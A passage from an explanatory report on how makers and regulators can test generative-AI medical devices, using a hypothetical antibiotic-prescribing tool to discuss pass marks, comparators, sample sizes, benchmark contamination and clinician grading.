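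Lenz's criticism matters more for setting a pass mark. An acceptance criterion is a result, fixed before testing, that a tool must reach to pass. It should come from the design inputs, the written requirements for the product. For example, a requirement that a blood-glucose meter read within a certain margin of the laboratory value already contains its pass mark. Lenz objects that the FDA does not discuss how makers should write such requirements for products whose outputs vary, and says this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk and testing methods.

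The requirement "The tool shall give an appropriate recommendation" has no pass mark. To set one, the maker would have to break the free-text answer into parts that someone can mark, such as the drug, the dose and each stated fact about the patient, and then say which combinations are acceptable.

There is little precedent to follow. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. By that description, UpDoc would be a poor model for a tool in which the LLM itself chooses the drug.

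Comments on the discussion paper closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. Just after the deadline, FDA and MHRA officials discussed frameworks for generative AI at a conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The FDA was still planning to develop its policy in early November, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). For now, the maker has to propose and defend its own pass mark.

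### Compared with whom?

Suppose the antibiotic tool recommends a suitable drug for 90% of patients. Whether that is good depends on what would happen without the tool, so the test needs a comparator as well as a reference standard. The reference standard is the answer treated as correct and the method used to decide it. The maker scores both the tool's answers and the comparator's against this standard.

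Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA as considering two comparators for many generative AI devices. One is a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, and the other is "a median clinician in practice". The maker could also compare the device with current practice, meaning what doctors at the hospital prescribed.

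A tool can be better than one of these comparators and worse than another. Suppose the hospital's past prescriptions were suitable for 82% of the test patients. The maker gives the same records to 21 ward doctors, whose median score is 88%. A panel of infection specialists, who agree on their answers after discussion, scores 95%. The tool's 90% is better than current practice and the median doctor, but worse than the panel.

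Current practice is the most informative comparator for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, because it includes tired doctors and missing results, which a controlled test leaves out. It is also the easiest comparator to beat if the hospital prescribes badly. The EU guidance defines the "state of the art" as what is generally accepted as good practice, so a notified body may not be satisfied with a tool that only improves on poor prescribing. Past records can also mislead, because a doctor may have avoided the usual drug for a good reason that nobody wrote down.

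Comparing the tool with a median clinician is a fairer test of ability, since both see the same information. But half the doctors are at least as good as the median, and the tool could make their prescribing worse if they defer to it. The FDA also asks whether the comparison should be with generalists or specialists. For the antibiotic tool, this should depend on who makes the decision now. If a ward doctor normally prescribes alone at night, comparing the tool with a specialist who would never have seen the patient is too strict a test.

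An expert panel suits cases where doctors disagree, but if its consensus is the reference standard, the panel scores 100% by definition and cannot also be a fair comparator. The maker could instead measure how often one specialist agrees with the consensus of the others. If that happens in 91% of cases, the tool's 90% agreement looks much better than it did against a perfect score.

Under the intended purpose, the doctor confirms each recommendation, so the FDA's suggestion of testing the clinician and device as a team also applies. The team could do better than the tool's 90% if doctors catch its mistakes, or worse than the doctors' own 82% if they abandon good choices, and testing the tool alone cannot show which will happen.

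US law may require another comparator. On the 510(k) route, the comparator is a device already on the market, such as older software that applies fixed prescribing rules, so outperforming the hospital's doctors would not be enough.

### Differences that matter to patients

With enough cases, a test can detect differences too small to matter. Suppose doctors choose the guideline's preferred drug for 90% of 10,000 patients and the tool does so for 91% of another 10,000. If the two were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, so it would be statistically significant. But if the extra 1% of patients would otherwise have received an equally effective second choice, hardly anyone would benefit.

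The opposite mistake is to treat a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. A small test may miss a large difference. To show that a tool is no worse than doctors, its maker should first choose a margin, the largest clinically acceptable shortfall, and then show that the true shortfall is probably smaller.

Suppose the margin is three percentage points, and the tool and the doctors each score 90% on separate groups of 500 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, which is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the results, runs from about 3.7 points worse to 3.7 points better. The tool fails despite its identical score because it could plausibly be more than three points worse than the doctors. With 1,000 patients in each group, the interval narrows to about 2.6 points either way, and the tool passes.

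Counting errors is not enough, because some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose doctors make ten errors per 100 patients, all of them courses of treatment that are two days too long. The tool makes four, but one is recommending penicillin for a patient with a severe penicillin allergy. The tool is more dangerous even though it makes fewer errors.

The maker therefore needs to define serious errors in writing before it sees any outputs. These might include recommending a drug the patient is severely allergic to, a dose that is dangerous for the patient's kidneys, or, for a patient who is getting worse, a drug that the latest culture shows will not work. Recommending an unnecessarily long course could go in a category with a looser limit.

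Excessive caution also needs a limit. The Chamber asks the FDA to count harm from sending patients to care they do not need, as well as harm from failing to send those who do need it. Similarly, an antibiotic tool that recommended the hospital's most powerful reserve drug for everyone would rarely leave an infection untreated, so it might score best if the maker's only pass mark concerned untreated infections. But it would encourage resistance to a drug that future patients may depend on.

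### How many cases a pass mark needs

Suppose the maker decides that serious errors must occur in fewer than 2% of cases. No regulator has set this number, so the maker has to justify it. If the hospital uses the tool for 10,000 patients a year, a 2% rate means 200 serious errors before doctors catch any of them. That might be tolerable if doctors working alone would make 400 serious errors with the same number of patients, but indefensible if they would make only 50.

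Finding no serious errors in 20 cases would be weak evidence that the tool meets the limit. A tool with a true serious-error rate of 2% would have a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of making none in 20 cases. The maker needs to test enough cases that a tool over the limit would be unlikely to get through them without a serious error. By convention, "95% confidence" means that a tool exactly at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time.

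If a tool's serious error rate is p, the chance of seeing no serious errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2%, this chance first falls below 5% at 149 cases, where 0.98¹⁴⁹ is 4.9%. So 149 cases without a serious error are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 2%.

The same calculation gives a shortcut called the rule of three. Set the chance of a clean result to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

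Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. After n cases with no errors, the maker can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. That limit is about 1% after 300 error-free cases and about 0.1% after 3,000.

If the plan allows one error, the maker has to add the chance of exactly one error to the chance of none. For 236 cases at a 2% error rate, the two chances are 4.1% and 0.8%, which again total 4.9%. Allowing two errors raises the requirement to 313 cases. The table gives the exact number of cases for three limits.

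| Serious errors must be below | No errors allowed | One error allowed | Two errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 cases | 93 cases | 124 cases |
| 2% | 149 cases | 236 cases | 313 cases |
| 1% | 299 cases | 473 cases | 628 cases |

A larger test costs more but gives a good tool a much better chance of passing, so the smallest test is not always the best choice for the maker. A tool with a true serious error rate of 0.5%, well below the 2% limit, would have a 47% chance of getting through 149 cases without a serious error, but a 79% chance of passing the 313-case test.

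The maker must also choose the number of cases and permitted errors in advance. Suppose it plans for 149 cases, finds one error, and then adds 87 more cases to reach the 236 in the table. Either test would be valid alone, but using both gives a tool with an error rate exactly at the limit two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 4.9% to 7.5%.

These calculations assume that each case is a different patient, chosen at random from those the tool is meant for. Running 15 patients' records ten times each gives 150 outputs but little information about how the tool will perform on the next patient. The calculations also assume that the markers notice every serious error. If they miss half, finding no serious errors in 149 cases supports an upper limit on the serious error rate of about 4% at best.

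A good average can hide a high error rate in one group of patients. If only ten of the 149 patients have severe kidney disease, finding no serious errors in those ten is still compatible with a serious error rate of up to 26% in such patients. To make a useful claim about this group, the maker would need a separate pass mark and many more patients with the condition.

The FDA accepts that makers cannot test every conceivable input to a generative AI device, and Lenz reports that it has asked for advice on sample sizes. Makers can test a random sample instead, but only if they know what population to sample from. Defining that population is feasible for the antibiotic tool, which reads hospital records for one kind of problem, but much harder for a chatbot that patients can ask about anything.

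Testing also cannot prove that an error will never happen. Even 500 allergy cases without an error would only show that the tool recommends a forbidden drug less than about 0.6% of the time. For a stronger guarantee, the maker can have ordinary software check the recommended drug against the allergy list and block any match. An engineer can inspect that rule directly, but the rule will still miss allergies that are not on the list.

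### Why a leaderboard does not set a pass mark

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on the same test, but the top model may still not be good enough. Suppose three models score 92%, 90% and 87% on a set of prescribing cases, with serious errors in 4%, 3% and 1% of them. The top model is well over the maker's 2% limit for serious errors, while the bottom one might pass a test with enough cases. The ranking doesn't show this because a dangerous dose and a slightly long course of treatment lower the score equally.

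A model's rank can also change while the model stays the same. If a better competitor appears, the leader drops to second place, but its patients are as safe as before. One model will rank first even if every model on the leaderboard is dangerous.

Innolitics favors shared tests for medical devices because FDA reviewers could compare scores across submissions. This could help in a 510(k) review, but the older device would have to be evaluated on the same test, and the maker would still need to state a limit on how much worse its own tool could perform on any one kind of error.

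## Testing with benchmarks

Most published claims about medical LLMs are based on benchmark scores, and the best-known medical benchmark is MedQA. It consists of multiple-choice questions from professional medical exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) reports that it has 12,723 questions in English, 34,251 in simplified Chinese and 14,123 in traditional Chinese. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. The model picks an option, and a program checks it against the answer key.

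### What a MedQA score measures

Researchers like examination questions because they are readily available, standardised and easy to score, as *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* points out. No doctor has to read the answers, and anyone can repeat the test. The pass mark of about 60% also gives researchers a human standard for comparison.

Models passed that mark some time ago. Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.6%, according to *ADRD-Bench* (2026), and OpenAI's o1-preview later reached 96%. MedQA is therefore no longer hard and barely separates the best models. On a sample of 500 questions, a score of 96% has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a model that scores 97% may be no better.

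A high score shows that a model can recall medical facts and apply them to a tidy description. A MedQA question about a pregnant woman with a bladder infection will mention the pregnancy, but the antibiotic tool has to find it in the record, perhaps in a note from another clinic. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) accepts such benchmarks as an early signal, but says they measure factual recall more than usefulness in practice and often test a single moment, although real care takes several steps.

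Some of the questions are also faulty. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) criticises MedQA for omitting information from some questions, so that a model loses marks for failing to reason about facts it was not given. A near-perfect score is therefore slightly suspicious, because a model that has already seen the answers can get even unanswerable questions right.

### Three categories from FDA scientists

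Three scientists at the FDA's device centre set out the alternatives. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, divide evaluation methods into three categories:

- **Benchmarking** runs a model on an established dataset and scores it with measures chosen in advance.
- **Human evaluation** relies on experts to establish the correct answers and judge the model's output.
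- **Model-based evaluation** uses a second model to judge the first, with people overseeing it.

For the antibiotic tool, these could be a set of prescribing questions with an answer key, a group of infection specialists reviewing its recommendations, and another LLM reviewing them. Garcia and colleagues consider human evaluation the most clinically relevant, but it is slow, expensive and variable. Model-based evaluation is cheap at large scale, but any error in the judging model carries over into the result. They expect a combination of methods to work best. Their paper is research and sets no requirements for makers, but it indicates how some of the agency's scientists think.

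They have several objections to benchmarks. One is that the tasks are narrow and the data too uniform, so a model can do well on the test and struggle in practice. They cite a study by Yao and colleagues, who modeled a test on the practical exams in which medical students move between stations and deal with simulated patients. Models that did well on MedQA had significant difficulty with this test.

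### Leaked questions and training to the test

Another objection is contamination, also called data leakage. Developers train LLMs on large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where published benchmark questions often appear with their answers. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer without being able to solve a similar problem.

Even partial leakage can inflate a score. Suppose a model can correctly answer 85% of questions it has never seen, but 40% of a benchmark's questions leaked into its training text and it gets all of those right. It will score 91% (0.6 × 85% + 40%) instead of 85%. The maker of the antibiotic tool usually cannot correct for this because it does not know what the supplier used for training.

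Researchers can look for leakage by changing the questions and seeing whether the score falls. Garcia and colleagues report that, in a test by Xia and colleagues, scores fell by an average of 39.4% across 51 models after subtle changes to HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A drop like this suggests that the models had memorised answers, but it can also occur if the new problems are harder.

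Training to the test can happen even if nothing leaked. Suppose the maker writes 20 versions of the tool's instructions, tries each on the same 200 cases and keeps the best. If every version is really 90% accurate and the results vary independently, the best one will score about 94% by luck. In practice, the versions tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but the best score would still be too high. The maker can avoid this by testing the final design on a second set of cases that nobody has used before.

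A dispute in 2026 showed how hard it is to settle whether test data are contaminated. A study in *Nature Medicine* compared three general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two products built for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* reports that the general-purpose models did better on every evaluation, including 500 MedQA questions and a set of queries from real clinicians. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* notes that these models may have been trained on examination questions. It also reports that OpenEvidence called the data "contaminated", partly because the researchers had not published the clinicians' queries.

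Unpublished questions are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check whether they are fair. One solution is to keep writing new questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents MedEvalArena, a benchmark that researchers can regenerate, so that leaked questions soon become useless. Another is to have an independent organisation keep the questions secret and run the test for everyone. The law firm WSGR reports that the FDA asks in its 2026 discussion paper whether qualified third parties could do this.

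### Testing the product as sold

In that paper, the FDA suggests making benchmarks a regular part of review before sale. The benchmarks would test the final product as configured for use, and a score for the foundation model alone would probably not be enough. WSGR explains that a product's performance also depends on its instructions, retrieval step, safeguards, workflow and screen design. The antibiotic tool could run on a model that scores 96% on MedQA and still recommend penicillin to an allergic patient because the retrieval step missed the allergy list. The hospital's guideline could also make the tool better at choosing antibiotics than the foundation model alone.

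The FDA proposes ten elements for device benchmarking, and the maker would use those that fit the product's intended use and risk. The elements fall into three main groups, plus an extra group for agentic devices, which plan and carry out actions. The table applies Innolitics' list of the elements to the antibiotic tool.

| Group | Element | Possible question for the antibiotic tool |
|---|---|---|
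| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Does it flag a patient whose results suggest sepsis? |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Does it decline to advise on pneumonia without refusing ordinary urinary cases? |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | Does it refer the doctor to a specialist when no listed drug is safe? |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and task fidelity | Does it apply the current guideline to pregnant patients? |
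| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Does it ask for a missing allergy history? |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Does it adjust the dose for poor kidney function? |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Do doctors understand the dose and the warnings? |
| Generalizability | Robustness and reproducibility | Does it give the same advice when someone rewords the record? |
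| Generalizability | Subgroup performance | Is it as accurate for patients over 85 as for younger adults? |
| Agentic conduct | Agentic competencies | If it drafts prescriptions, does it wait for a doctor's approval? |

Innolitics reports that the FDA also wants makers to set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance, and to base scoring rules on guidelines or have experts validate them. The people who judge the answers should be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. The agency names contamination, lack of representativeness and saturation as problems with public benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when scores are already so high that it can't distinguish between products.

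A maker could use published tests or write its own. Lenz thinks benchmarking and the clinical testing that would follow it are essentially verification and validation under new names. This is mostly right for tests the maker writes from its own specification. It is less true of a published benchmark, which was written without that specification and may test things the product isn't meant to do.

### Three test items

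**Kidney function.** The maker could start with the record of an 84-year-old woman who weighs 48 kg and has a blood creatinine of 110 µmol/L, which looks only slightly high. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove. The standard Cockcroft–Gault formula for women estimates how fast they do so:

(140 − age) × weight × 1.04 ÷ creatinine = 56 × 48 × 1.04 ÷ 110 ≈ 25 ml per minute

Suppose the hospital's guideline rules out nitrofurantoin below 45 ml per minute. The tool fails if it recommends that drug. A second version of the record changes only the creatinine, to 60 µmol/L, which raises the estimate to about 47 and makes nitrofurantoin acceptable. A tool that ignores kidney function and always picks nitrofurantoin would fail the first version and pass the second, so testing both gives more information than testing either alone.

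A third version gives the original result in the units American laboratories use, 1.24 mg/dL, so the correct advice is the same as in the first version. A tool that misses the change of units would calculate a clearance of more than 2,000 ml per minute, which is impossible in a human.

**Knowing when to defer.** In this item, a urine culture shows resistance to every tablet in the guideline, and the patient once had a severe reaction to the injected alternative. The correct output names no drug and recommends calling a microbiologist. If the benchmark contained only cases like this, a tool that always deferred would get full marks, so the maker needs ordinary cases too. Suppose the maker writes 100 cases that call for a specialist and 300 that do not. A tool that defers in 98 of the first group and 90 of the second catches nearly all the specialist cases, but it also defers unnecessarily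 in 30% of the cases it was bought to help with, so each group needs its own pass mark.

**Stability under rewording.** The maker takes 50 patient records and writes each in six ways that should not affect the treatment, for example by replacing "urinary tract infection" with "UTI", moving the allergy list to the end or adding typing errors. The maker then runs the tool five times on each version, which gives 30 outputs per patient and 1,500 in all, but from only 50 patients.

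An average score would not show how consistent the tool is. Suppose a tool is run 30 times on each of 50 patients and 98% of its outputs are right. It would get all 30 outputs right for only about 55% of patients if its errors were random (0.98³⁰), but for 49 of the 50 if every error involved the same patient. The maker should therefore report how many patients received acceptable advice in every run, as well as the overall score.

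### The Oxford study

All of these items test the software without a user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when people use it. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had supplied the lists of relevant conditions.

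The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
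| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using an LLM were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out important details. In the full set of conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of cases, well below their score when tested alone, and participants often did not include it in their final answer. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

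Bean and colleagues then tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it had a success rate below 20%. An LLM playing the patient was not a good substitute for the human participants. The simulated patients did better than the participants, and their results for naming conditions were unrelated to the participants' results.

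The study is limited by its use of models from 2024 and of participants who were reading about an illness, not suffering from one. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, which gave an advantage to answers that named more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. This may explain part of the gap between models and people, but not why participants chose no better course of action than the control group.

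The antibiotic tool also differs in that it reads the record itself and its user is a doctor, so a patient's vague first message matters less. But it can still miss an allergy that staff recorded in the wrong place, and a doctor can still ignore good advice. The maker should not assume that the gap would be as large as in Oxford, or that there would be no gap.

### Do scores predict clinical performance?

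Kim and Yoon (2025) collected 702 clinical evaluations of 85 LLMs from 168 studies and compared them with the models' scores on MedQA and similar benchmarks. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.59, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means there is no consistent relationship. Benchmarks are therefore useful for deciding which models to try first, but many models would still rank quite differently in clinical use.

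Kim and Yoon also found that the benchmarks agreed with one another much more closely than with clinical performance. High scores on four examination-style benchmarks therefore provide less evidence than they may seem to. The correlation could also be weaker among today's best models, whose examination scores are nearly identical.

More recent results show that LLMs know guidelines much better than they use them. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten LLMs on 1,536 items that physicians wrote at three levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.975 to 0.997 for knowledge of guidelines, 0.292 to 0.658 for standardised clinical scenarios, and 0.182 to 0.447 for real-world laboratory scenarios. The models' ranking also changed between levels.

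The most useful part for the antibiotic tool is the breakdown of the real-world scores, where the models averaged 0.770 for identifying the clinical information but only 0.165 for matching it to evidence and 0.160 for formulating recommendations. A tool with the same weakness would find the poor kidney result and then fail to connect it to the guideline. The scores don't measure the share of patients who would receive safe advice, and the materials were all in Chinese. The automated grading was also less reliable for applying evidence, where the models did badly.

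Some medical benchmarks are still hard for current models, even though MedQA is not. Another example is BRIDGE, a benchmark from the US hospital group Mass General Brigham that uses text from health records, case reports and consultations. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that the best models scored only 44.8% on BRIDGE in June 2026, despite scoring about 92 on medical examinations.

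Harder benchmarks can reduce only part of the difference between test results and real use, according to Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. They reanalysed, in steps, the Oxford data on naming conditions. The models' score fell from 95% to 83% when patients instead of doctors wrote the questions, and to 64% when the exchange became a conversation. A better benchmark could reproduce both changes. The remaining fall, from 64% to 34%, depended on what people did with the advice, which no test of a model's answers can measure. Raman and colleagues warn that the split is approximate and may not apply elsewhere. The proportions could be very different for a tool that reads records for doctors.

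### The case for shared benchmarks

*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* recommends using benchmarks only to find promising models, and never to justify deploying one. This is slightly too strict for medical devices. A manufacturer also needs to show that its finished product performs specific tasks reliably, and a benchmark can be a good way to test that.

The cost of building a benchmark is a strong reason to share it. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,100 tasks based on primary care doctors' questions to specialists. Experts made 12,747 annotations on 4,249 possible management options to identify which could cause harm. Few small companies could pay for that, but once the annotations exist, many products can be tested against them. The results were also more informative than an examination score. Depending on the system, following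 its advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test.

If the supplier updates the foundation model, the maker can also rerun a fixed benchmark overnight and see what changed, whereas a new panel of doctors might apply slightly different standards. Reviewers could compare two products' scores on the same benchmark without having to work out whether one maker chose easier patients.

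Antibiotics are hard to cover in a shared benchmark because resistance varies between places. Trimethoprim may be a sensible choice in one hospital and a poor one in another. The benchmark would have to include a local guideline and resistance data with every case, and then test whether the tool follows them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants industry and standards bodies to help the FDA develop evaluation standards. They could help with details like this, but companies should not see the secret questions used to test their own products.

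### What a score can support in the EU and Great Britain

Under the EU's guidance on medical software, a benchmark can help demonstrate technical performance, one of the three parts of clinical evidence. The kidney and rewording items are well suited to this. The notified body would need to know which version of the product the maker tested, where the cases came from, who decided the correct answers and whether the developers had seen them. The foundation model's MedQA score would be background information at most.

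A benchmark score alone cannot establish clinical performance, meaning whether the tool helps patients when it is used. The MDR defines clinical data as safety or performance information that comes from using a device, and the older EU directive behind British law uses nearly the same words. Testing the antibiotic tool on invented cases is hard to describe as using it, however many it gets right.

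In Great Britain, if the antibiotic tool is in Class I, no approved body would stop the maker from relying too heavily on a benchmark. A hospital considering the tool can still ask for the results by type of error and patient group, and for evidence from doctors who have used it.

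## Having clinicians grade the answers

A program can mark a multiple-choice test, but the antibiotic tool writes sentences, and many answers can be correct. "Take nitrofurantoin for three days" and "a three-day course of nitrofurantoin" are the same advice, and for some patients another drug would work equally well. The maker can ask clinicians to grade the answers, but then it has to show that the grades are reliable.

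### Deciding what counts as a good answer

In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the FDA defines a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" about a patient or case. If clinicians set that standard, the FDA asks how many took part, what their qualifications were, what information they saw and which grading protocol they followed. It also asks how the maker blinded the clinicians and settled disagreements, and how much their judgements varied. The guidance is still on the FDA's list of documents to finalise. The examples in the guidance are tasks such as classifying a disease or outlining an area on a scan, so a maker whose product writes free text has to decide what clinicians should grade.

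A prescribing guideline can settle much of this. *GP or ChatGPT?* tested six LLMs on 24 short patient descriptions, half of which called for no antibiotic. The researchers used national guidelines to write a separate answer for each of four countries, covering whether to prescribe, which drug and for how long. The right answer for one patient could therefore differ between Norway and the United States. The maker of the antibiotic tool would need the version of the hospital's own guideline that applied at the time of the test.

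The maker can then turn the guideline into a rubric, a set of written marking rules. The table shows a possible rubric for the 84-year-old woman whose poor kidney function rules out nitrofurantoin.

| Part of the answer | Acceptable | Minor error | Serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Any drug the guideline allows for her | Would work, but kills more kinds of bacteria than necessary | Nitrofurantoin, or a drug she is allergic to |
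| Dose | Within the guideline's range for her kidneys | Slightly outside the range, with no likely effect | High enough to harm her or too low to work |
| Facts about her | All match the record | A mistake that could not affect treatment | A mistake that could change treatment |
| Warnings | All that the guideline requires | One missing that is unlikely to matter | One missing that would have changed the prescription |

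Grading minor and serious errors separately makes the results much more useful. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought prompting in a GPT chatbot for BCID2 interpretation and stewardship*, evaluators graded a chatbot's advice on the results of a rapid blood-culture test. They rated 63% of its antibiotic recommendations optimal, compared with 94% for the hospital's antibiotic specialists, but judged only 8% of its drug choices harmful or inadequate (0% for the specialists). Many of the others that fell short were merely broader than necessary.

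The rubric also has to define "hallucination". *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports hallucination rates in medical summarisation ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. These rates come from different models and tasks, and may also rest on different definitions, so a maker can't safely compare its rate with another study's.

### Choosing and blinding the graders

Graders need enough expertise to notice subtle mistakes. For the antibiotic tool, that probably means infection specialists or specialist pharmacists, even though its users are ward doctors. Graders should also be independent of the maker. The FDA is considering whether outside organisations could supply the graders, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

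Garcia and colleagues recommend blinding, randomisation and a structured framework to limit bias among expert graders. A grader who knows that a recommendation came from software may judge it more harshly or more leniently than the same words from a colleague. The maker can shuffle the tool's answers together with doctors' answers and present them all in the same layout. Blinding may still fail if the tool has a recognisable style, so it is worth asking the graders afterwards to guess where each answer came from.

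The graders should work without seeing each other's grades. If two disagree, a third can decide, or the two can discuss the case. Discussion often uncovers a simple oversight, but a junior grader may give way to a senior one, so the maker should keep the original grades as well as the final ones.

Graders will still disagree on some answers, because the guideline is vague or good doctors differ. These cases tend to be the hard ones, so the maker should not drop them. Suppose the graders agree on 180 of 200 answers and accept 171 of those, which is 95%. The true figure for all 200 could be anywhere from 85.5%, if the other 20 were all unacceptable, to 95.5%, if they were all acceptable. The maker should report that range, and should decide before the test how to count such cases.

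### Measuring agreement with kappa

Suppose two specialists each grade the same 100 answers:

| | Second specialist accepts | Second specialist rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist accepts | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First specialist rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two clinicians agree on 90 answers, but they would often agree even if they graded at random, because each accepts 90% of answers. Both would accept an answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would reject it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance.

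Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders get beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The 0.44 here is a problem because the two specialists disagreed about most of the possible errors. Of the 15 answers that at least one specialist rejected, both rejected only five.

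But kappa depends on how common errors are. If the specialists had each rejected half the answers and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8. A good tool makes few errors, so its graders can have a low kappa even if they disagree about only a few answers. For this reason, the maker should give the assessor the whole table, not just kappa.

For scales with several grades, weighted kappa measures agreement between graders and counts near misses as partial agreement. In another case study from the AI Airlock pilot, two radiologists scored the conclusions of radiology reports from 0 to 10 on qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The MHRA describes their agreement as only fair by weighted kappa, and suggests using three or five levels instead. This seems sensible, because few people could say what separates a 6 from a 7 for completeness.

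Two graders can also agree perfectly because both miss the same mistake. The maker can check for this by planting known errors among the answers. If the graders catch 16 of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing some of the tool's own errors too.

### The SmartGuideline test

The company AutoMedica tested its decision-support tool, SmartGuideline, in the AI Airlock pilot. The tool answers doctors' questions using guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and drug information from the British National Formulary (BNF), a standard UK reference. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and an LLM then writes an answer from them.

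Each doctor in the test received a random question based on NICE guidance or the BNF and answered it using either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o, without being told which. Evaluators then checked the systems' outputs by hand. They counted a hallucination as major if it could influence diagnosis or treatment, and as minor otherwise. They recorded an omission when a system gave no answer or wrongly reported that it lacked the information it needed.

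| Version tested | System | Answers | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| Early | ChatGPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later | ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

One of the early figures is doubtful. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports the same 35 omissions in 333 SmartGuideline answers, which is 10.5%. Adding ChatGPT's 80 answers to those 333 makes 413, so someone may have used the combined total as SmartGuideline's count. This possible error doesn't change the conclusion, but an assessor would want an explanation.

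The early version had strict rules against hallucination and coped badly with small changes in wording. Even the later version could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". Still, omissions became much rarer between versions and no hallucinations appeared, so a maker cannot assume that avoiding one means accepting many of the other. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* also reports that using several cooperating LLM agents for stroke treatment advice reduced both hallucinations, from 33.6% to 20.6%, and omissions, from 38.5% to 24.5%.

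Finding no hallucinations in 436 answers is compatible with a true hallucination rate of up to about 0.7%, by the rule of three (3 ÷ 436). If the evaluators caught only 80% of hallucinations, the limit rises to about 0.9%. Participants in the MHRA's workshop warned that even experienced reviewers can miss hallucinations, and the case study doesn't report kappa or any other measure of agreement between the evaluators.

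AutoMedica rightly chose its sample size in advance. Assuming no hallucinations from SmartGuideline and about 5% from ChatGPT, it calculated that 203 answers from each would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But a test large enough to show that one system beats another may be too small to show that the better one is safe. Even if all 203 answers had been free of hallucinations, the upper confidence limit on the hallucination rate would have been about 1.5%.

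### What beating ChatGPT shows

The Airlock team wanted to know whether retrieval could reduce hallucinations, and a general chatbot without the guideline database is a reasonable control for that. The comparison is much less useful for deciding whether SmartGuideline is good enough for patients, because the questions came from the same guidelines that SmartGuideline searches, while the chatbot had to rely on its training.

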